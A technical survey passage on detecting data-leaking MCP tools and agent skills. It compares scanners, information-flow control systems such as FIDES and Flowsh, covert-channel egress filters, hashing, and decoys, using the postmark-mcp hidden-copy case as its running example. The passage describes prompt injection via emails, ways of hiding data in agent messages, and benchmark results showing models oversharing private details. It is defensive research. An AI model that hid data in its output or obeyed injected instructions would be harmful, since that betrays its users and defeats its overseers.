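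A tool picked at random has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking, and an alarm from the combination only raises that to about 1 in 70. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm, checking all the combination's alarms would take about 1,100 hours. Checking Cisco's alarms would take about 24 hours and find only five fewer leaks.

A tool that passes Cisco's scanner is also less likely to leak than one that passes the combination, although Cisco's scanner misses more leaks. The combination passes so few harmless tools that leaking tools make up a larger share of those it passes.

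Leaking tools may be much rarer than 1 in 100. The largest registry surveys confirmed that 0.10–0.16% of skills were malicious in any way. If 0.16% of tools leaked, about 1 in 5 alarms from Cisco and about 1 in 450 from the combination would be correct.

Cisco's result depends on very few cases, because its false positive rate comes from about seven wrongly flagged repositories out of 1,147. If it had wrongly flagged 14, only about 4 in 10 of its alarms would be correct when 1 tool in 100 leaks.

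The calculation also mixes two units. Hu and colleagues counted misses per tool but false positives per repository, and each repository held about four tools on average. The false positive rate per tool could be lower than the rate per repository, because one tool has less code for a scanner to flag, or higher, if the flagged repositories held more tools than the others.

The added leaks were ordinary transmissions written openly in the code, so the results are weak evidence of how well scanners catch covert channels. They also may not apply to every undeclared transmission. For example, a scanner looking for an unexpected connection would have missed the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent.

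### The choice of malicious examples

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on skills instead of MCP tools. Its collection has 4,000 popular harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 were found in the wild and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. The researchers built the other 3,214 and checked them in a sandbox.

| Scanner | All malicious skills caught | Wild malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
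|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 93% | 98% | 37% |
| Tencent | 87% | 74% | 16% |
| Snyk | 29% | 77% | 2% |
| VirusTotal | 22% | 88% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal does poorly on the whole collection but very well on the wild skills. It does well there because 609 of the 703 wild skills tried to install malware, which antivirus scanners are good at recognising, and VirusTotal caught 99% of those. Only 18 of the wild skills were classed mainly as sending data out. VirusTotal caught three of them, while Cisco's scanner caught 14. Eighteen skills are too few for a precise estimate, but they are better evidence about leaks than VirusTotal's overall score of 88%.

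The full version of Sentry's scanner did best overall, catching 98% of the malicious skills and flagging 23% of the harmless ones. Guo and colleagues report that about 80% of its alarms were right, but half of the skills in their collection were malicious. If 1 skill in 100 were malicious, only about 4% of its alarms would be right.

Most of these scanners have more trouble catching leaks written as instructions than leaks written as code. Tencent's scanner caught 99% of the skills with malicious code but only 75% of those that relied on instructions to the agent.

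A scanner can also learn the quirks of a particular collection. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged skills from 11 public sources, including MalSkillBench, and trained simple text classifiers on them. When training and test skills came from the same sources, the best classifier scored 0.93 out of 1. On skills from sources that weren't in its training data, its score fell to 0.67. It still caught 96% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62% of the harmless ones, seemingly because it treated unfamiliar skills as dangerous.

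### SkillGate and the choice of threshold

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce false alarms by checking skills in two stages. It first searches a skill's text for 530 suspicious patterns and passes any skill with no matches. If it finds matches, it sends the passages around them to a language model, which classifies them as malicious or not.

The researchers tested it on 1,500 real harmless skills and 150 malicious ones made by hand:

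| Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 90% | 27% |
| Language model reading every file in full | 80% | 1.8% |
| SkillGate | 77% | 1.1% |

The language model removed nearly all of the false alarms but also dismissed some correct ones. At these rates, about 4 in 10 of SkillGate's alarms would be correct if 1 skill in 100 were malicious. SkillGate also sends the model 77% less text than full reading, so it costs less to run on a large registry.

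SkillGate reads a skill's Markdown files, which contain its instructions, so it could miss a leak in a separate script. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know SkillGate is in use. An attacker who knew the patterns could try to avoid them, and a skill that matches none never reaches the language model.

In the same test, Cisco's skill scanner with a language model caught only 18% of the malicious skills, compared with 93% in MalSkillBench. Both studies used the same language model. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's skill scanner on another 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills and got a third result:

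| Study | Cisco product | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | MCP scanner | 86% (input-sending leaks only) | 0.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Skill scanner with a language model | 93% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | Skill scanner with a language model | 18% | 0.7% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Skill scanner with a language model | 85% | 67% |

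The MCP scanner is a separate product, so its low false positive rate is weak evidence about the skill scanner. The other three rows probably differ partly because of the skills and partly because of the threshold, which is how serious a finding must be to count as an alarm. Yang and colleagues counted only findings that the scanner rated critical.

They also tried different thresholds on the version without a language model. Counting every finding caught 82% of the malicious skills but flagged 86% of the harmless ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. Counting only critical findings caught 5% of the malicious skills and flagged 0.6% of the harmless ones. A detection rate therefore means very little without its threshold and false positive rate.

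### Comparing declared and inferred permissions

SkillFortify checks whether a skill does more than its author says (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*). It infers the permissions the skill needs and compares them with those the skill declares. It covers eight resources, including files, the network and saved settings, and assigns each an access level of none, read, write or admin.

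A web address in a skill implies at least read access to the network, and a command that uploads data implies write access. If a note-formatting skill declares access only to files but contains an upload command, SkillFortify reports a violation.

Bhardwaj proves that if SkillFortify finds no violation, the operations it can extract from the skill stay within the skill's declared permissions. The proof doesn't cover commands that the skill assembles while running or code that it downloads later.

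This guarantee doesn't rule out a leak, because an email tool needs no extra permission to send a hidden copy. Bhardwaj says that the proof is about permissions and doesn't guarantee that malware will be detected.

SkillFortify also searches for known dangerous patterns. On 540 generated skills, half of them malicious, it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. It caught 28 of the 30 that sent data out over ordinary web connections. It did worse on MCP configuration files, catching 84% of the malicious ones, because such a file may contain only one command to examine.

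Pattern matching alone caught all 250. Bhardwaj had expected an additional check for encoded data combined with an outside connection to catch more, but it added none. That check is much simpler than the flow checking described earlier, so this result is weak evidence against flow checking in general.

The lack of false alarms may not carry over to real use, because the harmless skills tested were generated without suspicious behaviour, whereas real ones often run commands and use the network. Even for skills like those tested, the sample of 270 is small enough that Bhardwaj calculates the true false positive rate could be as high as 1.4%. At that rate, only about 4 in 10 alarms would be right if 1 skill in 100 were malicious.

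### Do more scanners help?

Scanners often report different problems in the same skill. Gao and colleagues compared four scanners' public reports on 386 skills and sorted the findings by how the suspected attack would work. About 80% of these findings appeared in only one scanner's report. For example, one scanner blocked a voice-message skill because it gave a script an access token, which works like a password, in a way that might expose it. The other three scanners passed the skill. A pass from one scanner is therefore weak evidence that the others would find nothing, though the disagreement doesn't show which scanner was right.

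A registry that uses several scanners has to decide what to do when their results differ. Flagging a tool if any scanner flags it accumulates every scanner's false alarms, as the MalTool combination did. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more malicious tools. In the registry survey by Etteib and colleagues, only 3 of the 133 skills flagged by both detectors were clear false alarms. But both detectors flagged only 23 of the 82 disguised malicious skills, so requiring agreement would have missed the other 59.

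Guo and colleagues tried combining general-purpose scanners for malicious code with scanners for manipulative instructions, and no combination worked well. They argue that the evidence is often in how a skill's parts relate to its advertised task. For example, an upload is normal in a backup tool but suspicious in a calculator. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend comparing what a tool's description promises with what its code does. This comparison would help with a calculator that uploads files, but less with a backup tool that uploads them to the wrong person.

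### Tools that run only as remote services

An overseer can't scan the source code of a tool offered only as a remote service, because they don't have it. A scanner can still read the tool's name, description and list of inputs, but the tool's author writes all of these and can avoid mentioning the leak. Even if the operator publishes the source code, the overseer usually can't confirm that the server is running that version.

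Running the client software in a sandbox records only what the user's machine sends and receives, so it misses leaks that happen on the operator's own machines. None of the detection rates above apply to those leaks.

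## What can an agent or overseer see while a tool is running?

Scanners examine a tool before anyone uses it. Once it is running, the agent and its overseer can also watch what it does, but the agent sees only a small part. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* that the agent reads a tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it accepts) before the call, and the response afterwards. The agent doesn't see any connections the tool makes to other servers.

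The test collection in *ToolGuardian* (2026) includes a PDF converter that also sends the document's contents over the network. An agent using such a converter sends it a file and gets text back, and sees only what it would see with a converter that doesn't leak.

### Where an overseer can watch

Some overseers place a broker between the agent and its tools to check and record every call. Herkos' *The malicious server*, a page by the developer of one such broker, explains that the broker would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the server added the hidden recipient after the agent's request had passed through the broker. The broker's log can prove that the agent asked the tool to send an email, but not what the tool then did. Cutting the tool off from the network would stop the leak, but would also stop the tool from sending emails.

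Herkos suggests that the user's machine could restrict which servers each tool may contact. That would stop many leaks, but not hidden copies that go through a permitted mail service:

| What the overseer watches | What it shows | Would it reveal a hidden copy sent through the same mail service? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls between the agent and the tool | Inputs and responses | No |
| Addresses a local tool contacts | The mail service | No |
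| Contents of a local tool's requests | Every recipient | Yes, if the overseer can decrypt them |
| The mail service's own log | Every recipient | Yes |

An agent with separate access to the log could do the last of these checks itself by comparing the logged recipients with the ones it had requested. There may be no such log for copies made on a remote operator's own machines.

### Do models notice when a tool asks for too much?

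An agent can see which inputs a tool requests, so it could notice a weather tool requesting a home address. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 2,000 attacks of 12 types includes "out-of-scope parameter" attacks, in which a tool requests information it doesn't need, such as the name of the language model the agent is using.

The highest success rate Zhang and colleagues observed was 75.83%. That figure also covers other attacks, such as malicious instructions in a tool's description, so it doesn't measure how often models handed over unnecessary data. They also found that more capable models were more vulnerable, because those models were better at using tools and following instructions.

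Models also volunteer data that a tool hasn't asked for. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three models 20 everyday tasks that involved personal information, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. They then counted the tool calls that contained at least one private detail the tool didn't need:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|
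| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

When the user wanted to email a manager to ask for a day off, all three models mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks. The models are old and the sample is small, so current models may do better. The test also didn't measure whether the models could recognise a suspicious tool. But a model that fails to detect unnecessary data in its own requests seems unlikely to reliably detect when a tool requests such data.

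Data can also spread from one tool to another. *AgentRaft* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a payment date in a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The tool that reads the log returns all the financial details in it, and the agent may email the auditor more than the date.

Li and Xu's remedy is a program that rewrites each call before it reaches the tool. It looks for private details, scores them and removes or generalises the ones that the tool doesn't need. The score is

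privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity),

with one term for each private detail. Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. The necessity term is 0 if the tool needs the detail and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent requests the weather at a named cancer hospital and includes its full address. The hospital's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Replacing all three with "New York, NY" reduces the total to 0, and the weather tool still works.

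On 307 calls by the three models, the rewriting reduced the total cost by 81–92%, but the researchers chose the scoring weights themselves. The program also misses many private details, detecting about 70% of locations and only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers.

This approach is useful against leaking tools because it also works on remote tools, which can't leak data they never receive. It helps much less with an email tool, which has to receive the whole email.

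### How FIDES tracks data

An overseer can also track data as the agent moves it between tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to take control of an agent that reads it.

FIDES works as follows:

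1. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and also records who may read it.
2. When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels, following the same principle as Denning's lattice. The result is untrusted if any part of it is. Only people who may read every part may read the result.
3. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the overseer's policy and blocks any call that breaks it.
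4. After the call, it labels the response according to the labels of the request and of any stored data that the tool is declared to read.

The policy can use two rules. Under the trusted-action rule, the agent may do something consequential, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Under the permitted-flow rule, the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

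Language models make this kind of tracking difficult because anything in the conversation might influence what a model writes next. FIDES therefore gives the model's output the combined label of the whole conversation. If the model reads one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, so FIDES would block many useful actions.

To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted data in variables. The main model, which plans the task, receives a variable's name but not its contents. It can have a second model read the variable and store its answer in another variable. The second model can't call any tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it send anything.

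### An email example

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise her two latest emails and send the summary to her manager, Bob. Alice, Bob and Carol are allowed to read the first email, and Alice, Bob and Dan are allowed to read the second. FIDES treats the text of both as untrusted because other people wrote it.

The agent calls a tool to fetch the emails, and FIDES stores their text in variables. The main model asks the second model for a summary, which goes into another variable. Only people who may read both emails may read the summary:

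{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Alice, Bob, Dan} = {Alice, Bob}.

The main model then submits a request to send Bob a message containing the summary. The request passes the trusted-action rule because Alice decided to send the message and chose Bob as the recipient. It passes the permitted-flow rule because Bob is allowed to read the summary.

If Alice had chosen Carol, the permitted-flow rule would block the message, since Carol isn't allowed to read the second email. An overseer who thinks Alice should be able to choose Carol can apply the trusted-action rule alone.

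Suppose the second email contains a hidden instruction to forward Alice's emails to a stranger. The main model never reads that email. The instruction might cause the second model to write a bad summary, but the second model can't forward anything. If the main model did open the email, its later decisions would count as untrusted, and the trusted-action rule would block the forwarding. The permitted-flow rule would block it too, because the stranger isn't allowed to read Alice's emails.

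### Limiting an answer to a few bits

Sometimes the main model needs information from an untrusted email to decide what to do next. For example, Alice might ask the agent to create a calendar event if an email contains a meeting request. The main model can prompt the second model for a yes-or-no answer and read only that answer.

FIDES records an answer's type as part of the answer's label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from eight options carries at most three. Free text has no fixed limit. The overseer can let the agent act on a one-bit answer from an untrusted source, since an attacker is very unlikely to take control of the model with a single bit.

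The same idea can limit how much secret information the agent releases, much as restricting the form of a bill does in Lampson's example. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so an overseer who wants to prevent leaks must also limit how many answers the agent releases.

### How well FIDES works

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 prompt injection tasks in four simulated settings. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks, none succeeded against the basic agent or FIDES. The agents completed fewer tasks, however, even when nobody was attacking them:

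| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

These results are for GPT-4o. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

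The labels in this test were better than an overseer could expect in practice. The researchers already knew where the attacks would be, and they marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. They also left out the limits on answer types, so the results don't show how well those limits work.

### Why FIDES can miss a leaking tool

The attacks in AgentDojo came through data that the tools read, not from malicious tools. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy and relies on declarations of what each tool reads and writes.

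Alice's email tool could add a hidden recipient after FIDES checks a request to send a summary to Bob and correctly allows it. FIDES would have no label for the hidden copy because the request lists only Bob.

An overseer could partly fix this by treating the tool's operator as another recipient of everything the tool receives. FIDES would then block a private email unless the operator is allowed to read it. This would work for remote tools too, but the overseer would have to decide in advance whether to trust the operator, and this check wouldn't detect whether the operator is leaking anything.

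FIDES also doesn't stop implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of action reveals a secret. For example, if Alice asks the agent to book a clinic appointment only if a test result is positive, the booking reveals the result even if the booking request doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues chose not to block these flows because blocking them would essentially stop the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured private information leaking through agents' choices on the web and found that four existing defences, including FIDES, made almost no difference.

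FIDES's model also excludes the timing of requests and the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES prevents undesired explicit flows, but the proof holds only if the labels and the declarations about each tool are correct.

### Asking for fewer approvals

When FIDES blocks a call, the overseer can ask a person to approve it. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. A request that would reveal a leak is less useful if it comes after dozens of harmless ones.

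*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on FIDES to reduce the number of approvals. Prudentia gives the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

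On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the tools are honest, so Prudentia, like FIDES, would miss the hidden recipient.

### Watching what a program does

Flowsh (Kim et al., November 2026) observes programs instead of relying on declarations. It covers the shell, the text interface an agent uses to run commands on a computer. One command can start several programs, and nobody can reliably predict which files and servers they will use.

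Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox. The operating system reports every file that the command opens, and all network traffic passes through a proxy. Flowsh combines the labels of everything the command has read so far. The proxy forwards a request only if data with the combined label may go to that server. Otherwise, it blocks the request, and the agent can ask the user for permission. Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command finishes, so the user can still reject them. It stores the labels with the files, so they still apply if another command reads the files weeks later.

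The researchers tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks, 19 prompt injection attacks and the 89 command-line tasks in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. They compared it with a sandbox that can't tell safe actions from unsafe ones and so needs many more approvals:

| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
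| Terminal-Bench tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |

In these tests, a simulated user correctly decided every request for approval. Real users will sometimes make mistakes, though fewer requests should help them make fewer. In 39 of the 45 attack runs that reached the model, the first request was about the attack itself.

The researchers also ran the tests with nobody available to approve anything. In these tests, all 51 attacks succeeded in the permissive sandbox, while Flowsh blocked all 40 that reached the model. But Flowsh completed only 58.8% of the office tasks, compared with 94.1% in the permissive sandbox. Tasks also took 17–34% longer with Flowsh.

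Flowsh could catch some leaks that FIDES would miss. For example, the PowerPoint skill described earlier ran a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files. Flowsh would detect the script opening private files and then trying to contact an outside server.

The policy would determine whether it blocked the upload. In the tests, a command could send private data anywhere as long as it had read nothing untrusted, and the researchers treated package registries as trusted. A leaking package from one of those registries could therefore have passed the check. Kim and colleagues note that an overseer can remove this exception, but the agent may then need more approvals for harmless work.

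Flowsh has other gaps as well:

- It checks which server a request goes to, not who an email is addressed to, so a hidden copy sent through a permitted mail service would pass.
- It stops every program when the command ends, so it isn't suited to a local MCP server that has to keep running between calls.
- It treats every file that a command opens as if it influenced everything the command does, which causes false alarms.

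Kim and colleagues describe two similar systems from 2026, Tether and ActPlane. ActPlane monitors the whole agent, not just its shell, but neither paper describes a way for users to approve exceptions.

### Filtering the agent's messages

Labels can show that a message should not go to a particular person, but they don't help when a message to an allowed recipient contains hidden data. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for this problem. Egress means everything that leaves a system, and a reference monitor is a checkpoint that nothing can bypass. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the filter.

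Every text message the agent sends goes through a series of ten techniques. Some look for passwords and other suspicious content. Others rewrite the message to remove choices that could carry a signal, for example by deleting invisible characters, standardising spacing or replacing synonyms with one standard word. The rest control when and how often the agent can send messages.

The filter also gives each destination an allowance of suspicious bits, which refills at a fixed rate. When a destination uses up its allowance, the filter can delay or block further suspicious messages. A block of *n* characters in base64, a common way to write data as text, can carry up to 6*n* bits, so a 43-character block can hold a 256-bit key.

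### Measuring what survives the filter

Metere tested the filter by hiding random bits in messages, passing the messages through the filter and trying to recover the bits. For a hidden bit *X* and a recovered bit *Y*, the measure of what survives is their mutual information,

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where the sum covers all four combinations of *x* and *y*. If the receiver always recovers the right bit, the result is 1 bit. If the recovered bit has nothing to do with the hidden one, the result is 0.

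Metere's method corrects for a known bias in small samples. It also avoids a problem with the simpler method of putting the receiver's error rate into the formula for a noisy channel given earlier. A receiver who is only guessing will rarely be right exactly half the time, and if 48% of the guesses happen to be right, that formula gives about 0.001 bits even though nothing got through.

Metere ran 20 trials for each channel in two modes. In the default mode, the filter blocks recognised credentials and makes changes that readers wouldn't notice, but only records other suspicious content. With full enforcement, it uses every technique.

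| Where the data was hidden | Reduction in default mode | Reduction with full enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters and text-direction codes | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
| Order of fields in structured data | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing and punctuation | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Base64 blocks | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | Not applicable | 100% |
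| Average for all text channels | 60.2% | 100% |

The 60% average overstates the default mode's protection. The mode closes some channels completely but leaves others fully open, and one open channel is enough for a leak. The filter still flagged every test message that used the open channels, so an overseer who read the log could have found those messages.

The 100% result applies only to the hiding methods and receivers that Metere tested. A better receiver might recover information from a message in which the tested receivers found nothing, and someone could invent a new hiding method. Even a perfect filter would leave a one-bit leak, because the agent can signal by sending a message or staying silent.

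Full enforcement also has drawbacks. Sending messages at a fixed pace makes users wait. Changing spacing and wording can damage tables or code. The filter is designed to overestimate how much data a message could hide, so it may block harmless attachments and random identifiers. The trials measured how well the filter removed hidden data, but not how often it would disrupt ordinary messages.

Images are harder to clean than text. An agent could signal through the overall brightness of each image, and the filter can't make all images equally bright without ruining them. By default, it rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, so each image can still carry 3 bits. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take 86 images.

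*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building similar protection into the operating system. Its gateway would control when messages leave and pad them to hide their true size.

Metere designed a filter to check what an agent sends. It could help if a malicious skill makes the agent hide data in its own messages, but it doesn't monitor a tool's own traffic.

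## Which of the older methods carry over to tools plugged into models?

Most of the older methods can be adapted to local tools, because the overseer can get the code and controls the machine it runs on. Very few work on remote tools.

### Comparing a tool with a reviewed version

For a tool, the equivalent of a clean reference chip is a version that someone has reviewed. Software is much easier to compare than chips, because two clean copies of a program are identical to the last bit, while two clean chips differ slightly in power use.

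An overseer can calculate a hash of the reviewed files, a short value that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. The host can then refuse to run files with any other hash, which pins the tool to the reviewed version. Pinning also blocks security fixes, so someone has to review each update, though they only need to read the lines that changed.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that a host has no built-in way to check that a tool is unchanged since the user approved it.

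Some publishers sign their releases, but *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a signature proves where a release came from, not what it does with data. If a publisher adds a leak, or updates a borrowed component to a compromised version, the release will still have a valid signature.

Reviewers often read source code on a site such as GitHub, but users install a package built from that code, and whoever built it could have altered it. With a reproducible build, anyone can rebuild the package from the same source and get exactly the same files. If the rebuilt files differ from the ones users install, the package needs a closer look.

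*No Snake Oil* (2026) cites research showing that mismatches between Python packages and their source code are common and not necessarily malicious.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) tried to rebuild packages from four registries, including npm and PyPI. Some packages had provenance records, which identify the exact source code they were built from. Verification succeeded more often for these packages, by 16.5 to 39.9 percentage points depending on the registry, even when the researchers ignored the records and worked out the source version another way. Most of the advantage therefore came from the working habits of developers who publish such records, so adding a record to a carelessly built tool would probably help much less.

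These checks all rely on the reviewed version being clean. If the reviewer missed a leak in that version, the hash will still match and the tool will keep leaking.

They also need files to compare. With a remote tool, the host can hash only the description and the list of inputs. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that servers publish signed records of these hashes in a public log, and that hosts check them before every call. This would expose a changed description, but the operator could still change the code without changing the description. Practitioners call it a "rug pull" when a server becomes malicious after gaining trust, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of how servers in the official MCP registry change between versions.

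### Confining a tool

Lampson's confinement carries over as a sandbox with an egress allowlist, which names the only servers the tool may contact. Operating systems already include what is needed to build one.

An allowlist of servers works well for a tool with little reason to use the network. It would have blocked the PowerPoint skill that uploaded users' files as a supposed backup, because nobody would have listed that skill's server. An allowlist fails when a permitted service can pass data on to strangers. Mitiga's test skill, for example, uploaded a project to GitHub, which many programmers have to allow.

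Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. Local MCP servers usually break this rule. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* explains that the host typically starts a server once and keeps it running for the whole session, so one process receives the inputs of every call. A tool could collect a password in one call and send it out during a later call that needs the network. Starting a fresh copy with an empty disk for each call would prevent this, but would slow the tool down.

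### Limiting how much a tool can send

Capacity limits become fixed formats and rate limits. Suppose a sandboxed weather tool may contact only its author's weather service, and a gateway accepts only requests that name one of 50,000 cities. The tool can still signal through its choice of city, which carries up to

log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits per request.

A 256-bit key would take 17 requests. With a limit of ten requests a day, the tool could leak the key in two days.

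Lampson's masking rule works better here than a lower limit. The gateway can check that the city is the one the agent asked about and allow one request per call. The tool can then signal only through the timing of the request and whether it sends one.

This doesn't work for emails, because any useful limit on their length would still leave room for a key.

### Planting decoys

Comparing traffic across runs carries over to local tools if the overseer can decrypt the traffic. The overseer can also run the old and new versions of a tool on the same input and check whether the new one sends anything extra.

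The overseer can't see what a remote tool's operator sends to others, but can plant a honeytoken, which is false data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as the password to an account that doesn't matter. *CanaryTrap* (2020) used this idea to detect misuse of data by apps connected to social networks. The method gives an app an email address and monitors the inbox for messages from unrecognised senders. It doesn't need the app developer's cooperation, so it should also work on a remote tool. Each tool needs its own decoy so that the overseer can tell which tool leaked the data.

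Suppose a fraction *f* of the records in a list are fake and a thief uses *m* records at random. The chance that the thief uses at least one fake is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

If 20% of the records are fake, a thief who uses ten of them has an 89% chance of being caught, compared with about 10% if only 1% are fake.

Tempting fakes should do better than random ones. *WiP* (2024), a paper on deception as a defence, describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn more by improperly referring customers to a private lender. The researchers added fake loan requests that promised large commissions. When fakes made up 20% of the list, they detected every loan that students referred to the private lender. But few people would want a fifth of their address book to be fake, and an agent might email a fake contact and cause a false alarm.

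A honeytoken reveals a leak only when someone uses the leaked data, so if the tool's author stores the data for a year first, the honeytoken won't reveal the leak until then. Some decoy files contain a beacon that contacts the defender when someone opens them, but *WiP* notes that the beacon may not work if the thief reads the file offline. Testing a tool with decoys only before approving it will also miss a leak that starts later.

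### postmark-mcp, method by method

The hidden copies sent by postmark-mcp would have escaped most of these methods:

| Method | Would it have worked? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the code with an earlier version or the genuine project | Yes | The extra line is visible |
| Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 | Yes, by keeping the leak out | The host would not have run version 1.0.16 |
| Checking a hash of the tool's description and inputs | No | The extra line changed neither |
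| Checking the publisher's signature | No | The same developer published the clean and leaking versions |
| Egress allowlist | No | The copies went through Postmark, which the tool had to contact |
| Rate limit | No | The copy needed no extra request |
| Tracking data inside the agent | No | The server added the address after the agent's request |
| Decoy email | Only if someone used the decoy | The developer could have stored it unread |
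| Postmark's delivery log | Yes | It lists every recipient |

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compares versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and finds that the only notable difference is the hidden recipient. The code shows that version 1.0.18 reported its version to the host as 1.0.0, so that number could not be used to spot the update.

Flow tracking inside the tool would probably have missed the leak too, unless its rules restricted each email to the recipients the user chose. A tester could look for a hidden recipient by changing the visible one and checking whether any address stays the same.

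The test would also have to cover the function that leaks. In the code that Snyk published, the tool added the hidden recipient to ordinary emails but not to emails based on a template, so a test that covered only templates would have missed the leak.

After sending an email, the tool gave the agent a success message with the recipient, the subject and a message ID, but no mention of the copy. Postmark's *Messages API* lets customers look up a message by its ID and see all its recipients, including hidden ones. A separate program could do this after every email and compare the result with the agent's request.

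A better-disguised tool could return a false ID, so checking the whole log is safer. Counting the emails would not have revealed the leak, because Postmark counts an email with several recipients as one message. Postmark keeps these records for 45 days by default, so a customer who checked at the end of October 2025 could still have found copies from the first day of the leak.

The tool also set Postmark to record when recipients opened emails or clicked links. Postmark can report this for hidden recipients, so if the developer had opened a copy, the developer's address might have appeared in those records too.

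### When a remote operator keeps a copy

Suppose a translation tool works well, but it runs on its author's server and the author saves a copy of each document. A second server runs the same software but deletes each document afterwards. Both servers can return the same replies after the same delay, since the author can save the copy after replying. No test from outside can therefore show which server keeps copies. A decoy document can reveal only that someone has used a copy.

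The user can send less data. The rewriting program described earlier removes private details that a tool doesn't need, but a translation tool needs the whole document. For confidential documents, the surest solution is a local tool that can't use the network.

Another option is a contract that forbids the operator to keep data, with audits to check compliance. An auditor can look inside the operator's systems, which no outside test can do, but sees only what the operator shows during the audit. Most individual users can't demand an audit. Also, as Lampson noted in 1973, a customer who never learns of a leak can't claim compensation for it.

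### Attested hardware

The operator can also try to prove which software handles the data. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists versions from Intel, AMD and ARM. For a remote tool, a full arrangement would work like this:

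1. The operator publishes the tool's source code, and outsiders review it and rebuild it to confirm its hash.
2. The operator adds the hash to a public log that nobody can secretly edit. This makes it hard to run a special version for one user without leaving a record.
3. The processor loads the software into the protected area and calculates its hash.
4. The processor signs a report containing the hash, with a key that the user can trace back to the manufacturer. This step is called remote attestation.
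5. The user's host checks the report against the log, then encrypts the data so that only the software in the protected area can read it.

Without the last step, the operator could copy the data before it reached the protected area.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. It would have confirmed that a server was running the leaking version of postmark-mcp. Someone still has to read the code, but the overseer of a remote tool would then be in about the same position as with a local one, which would be a large improvement.

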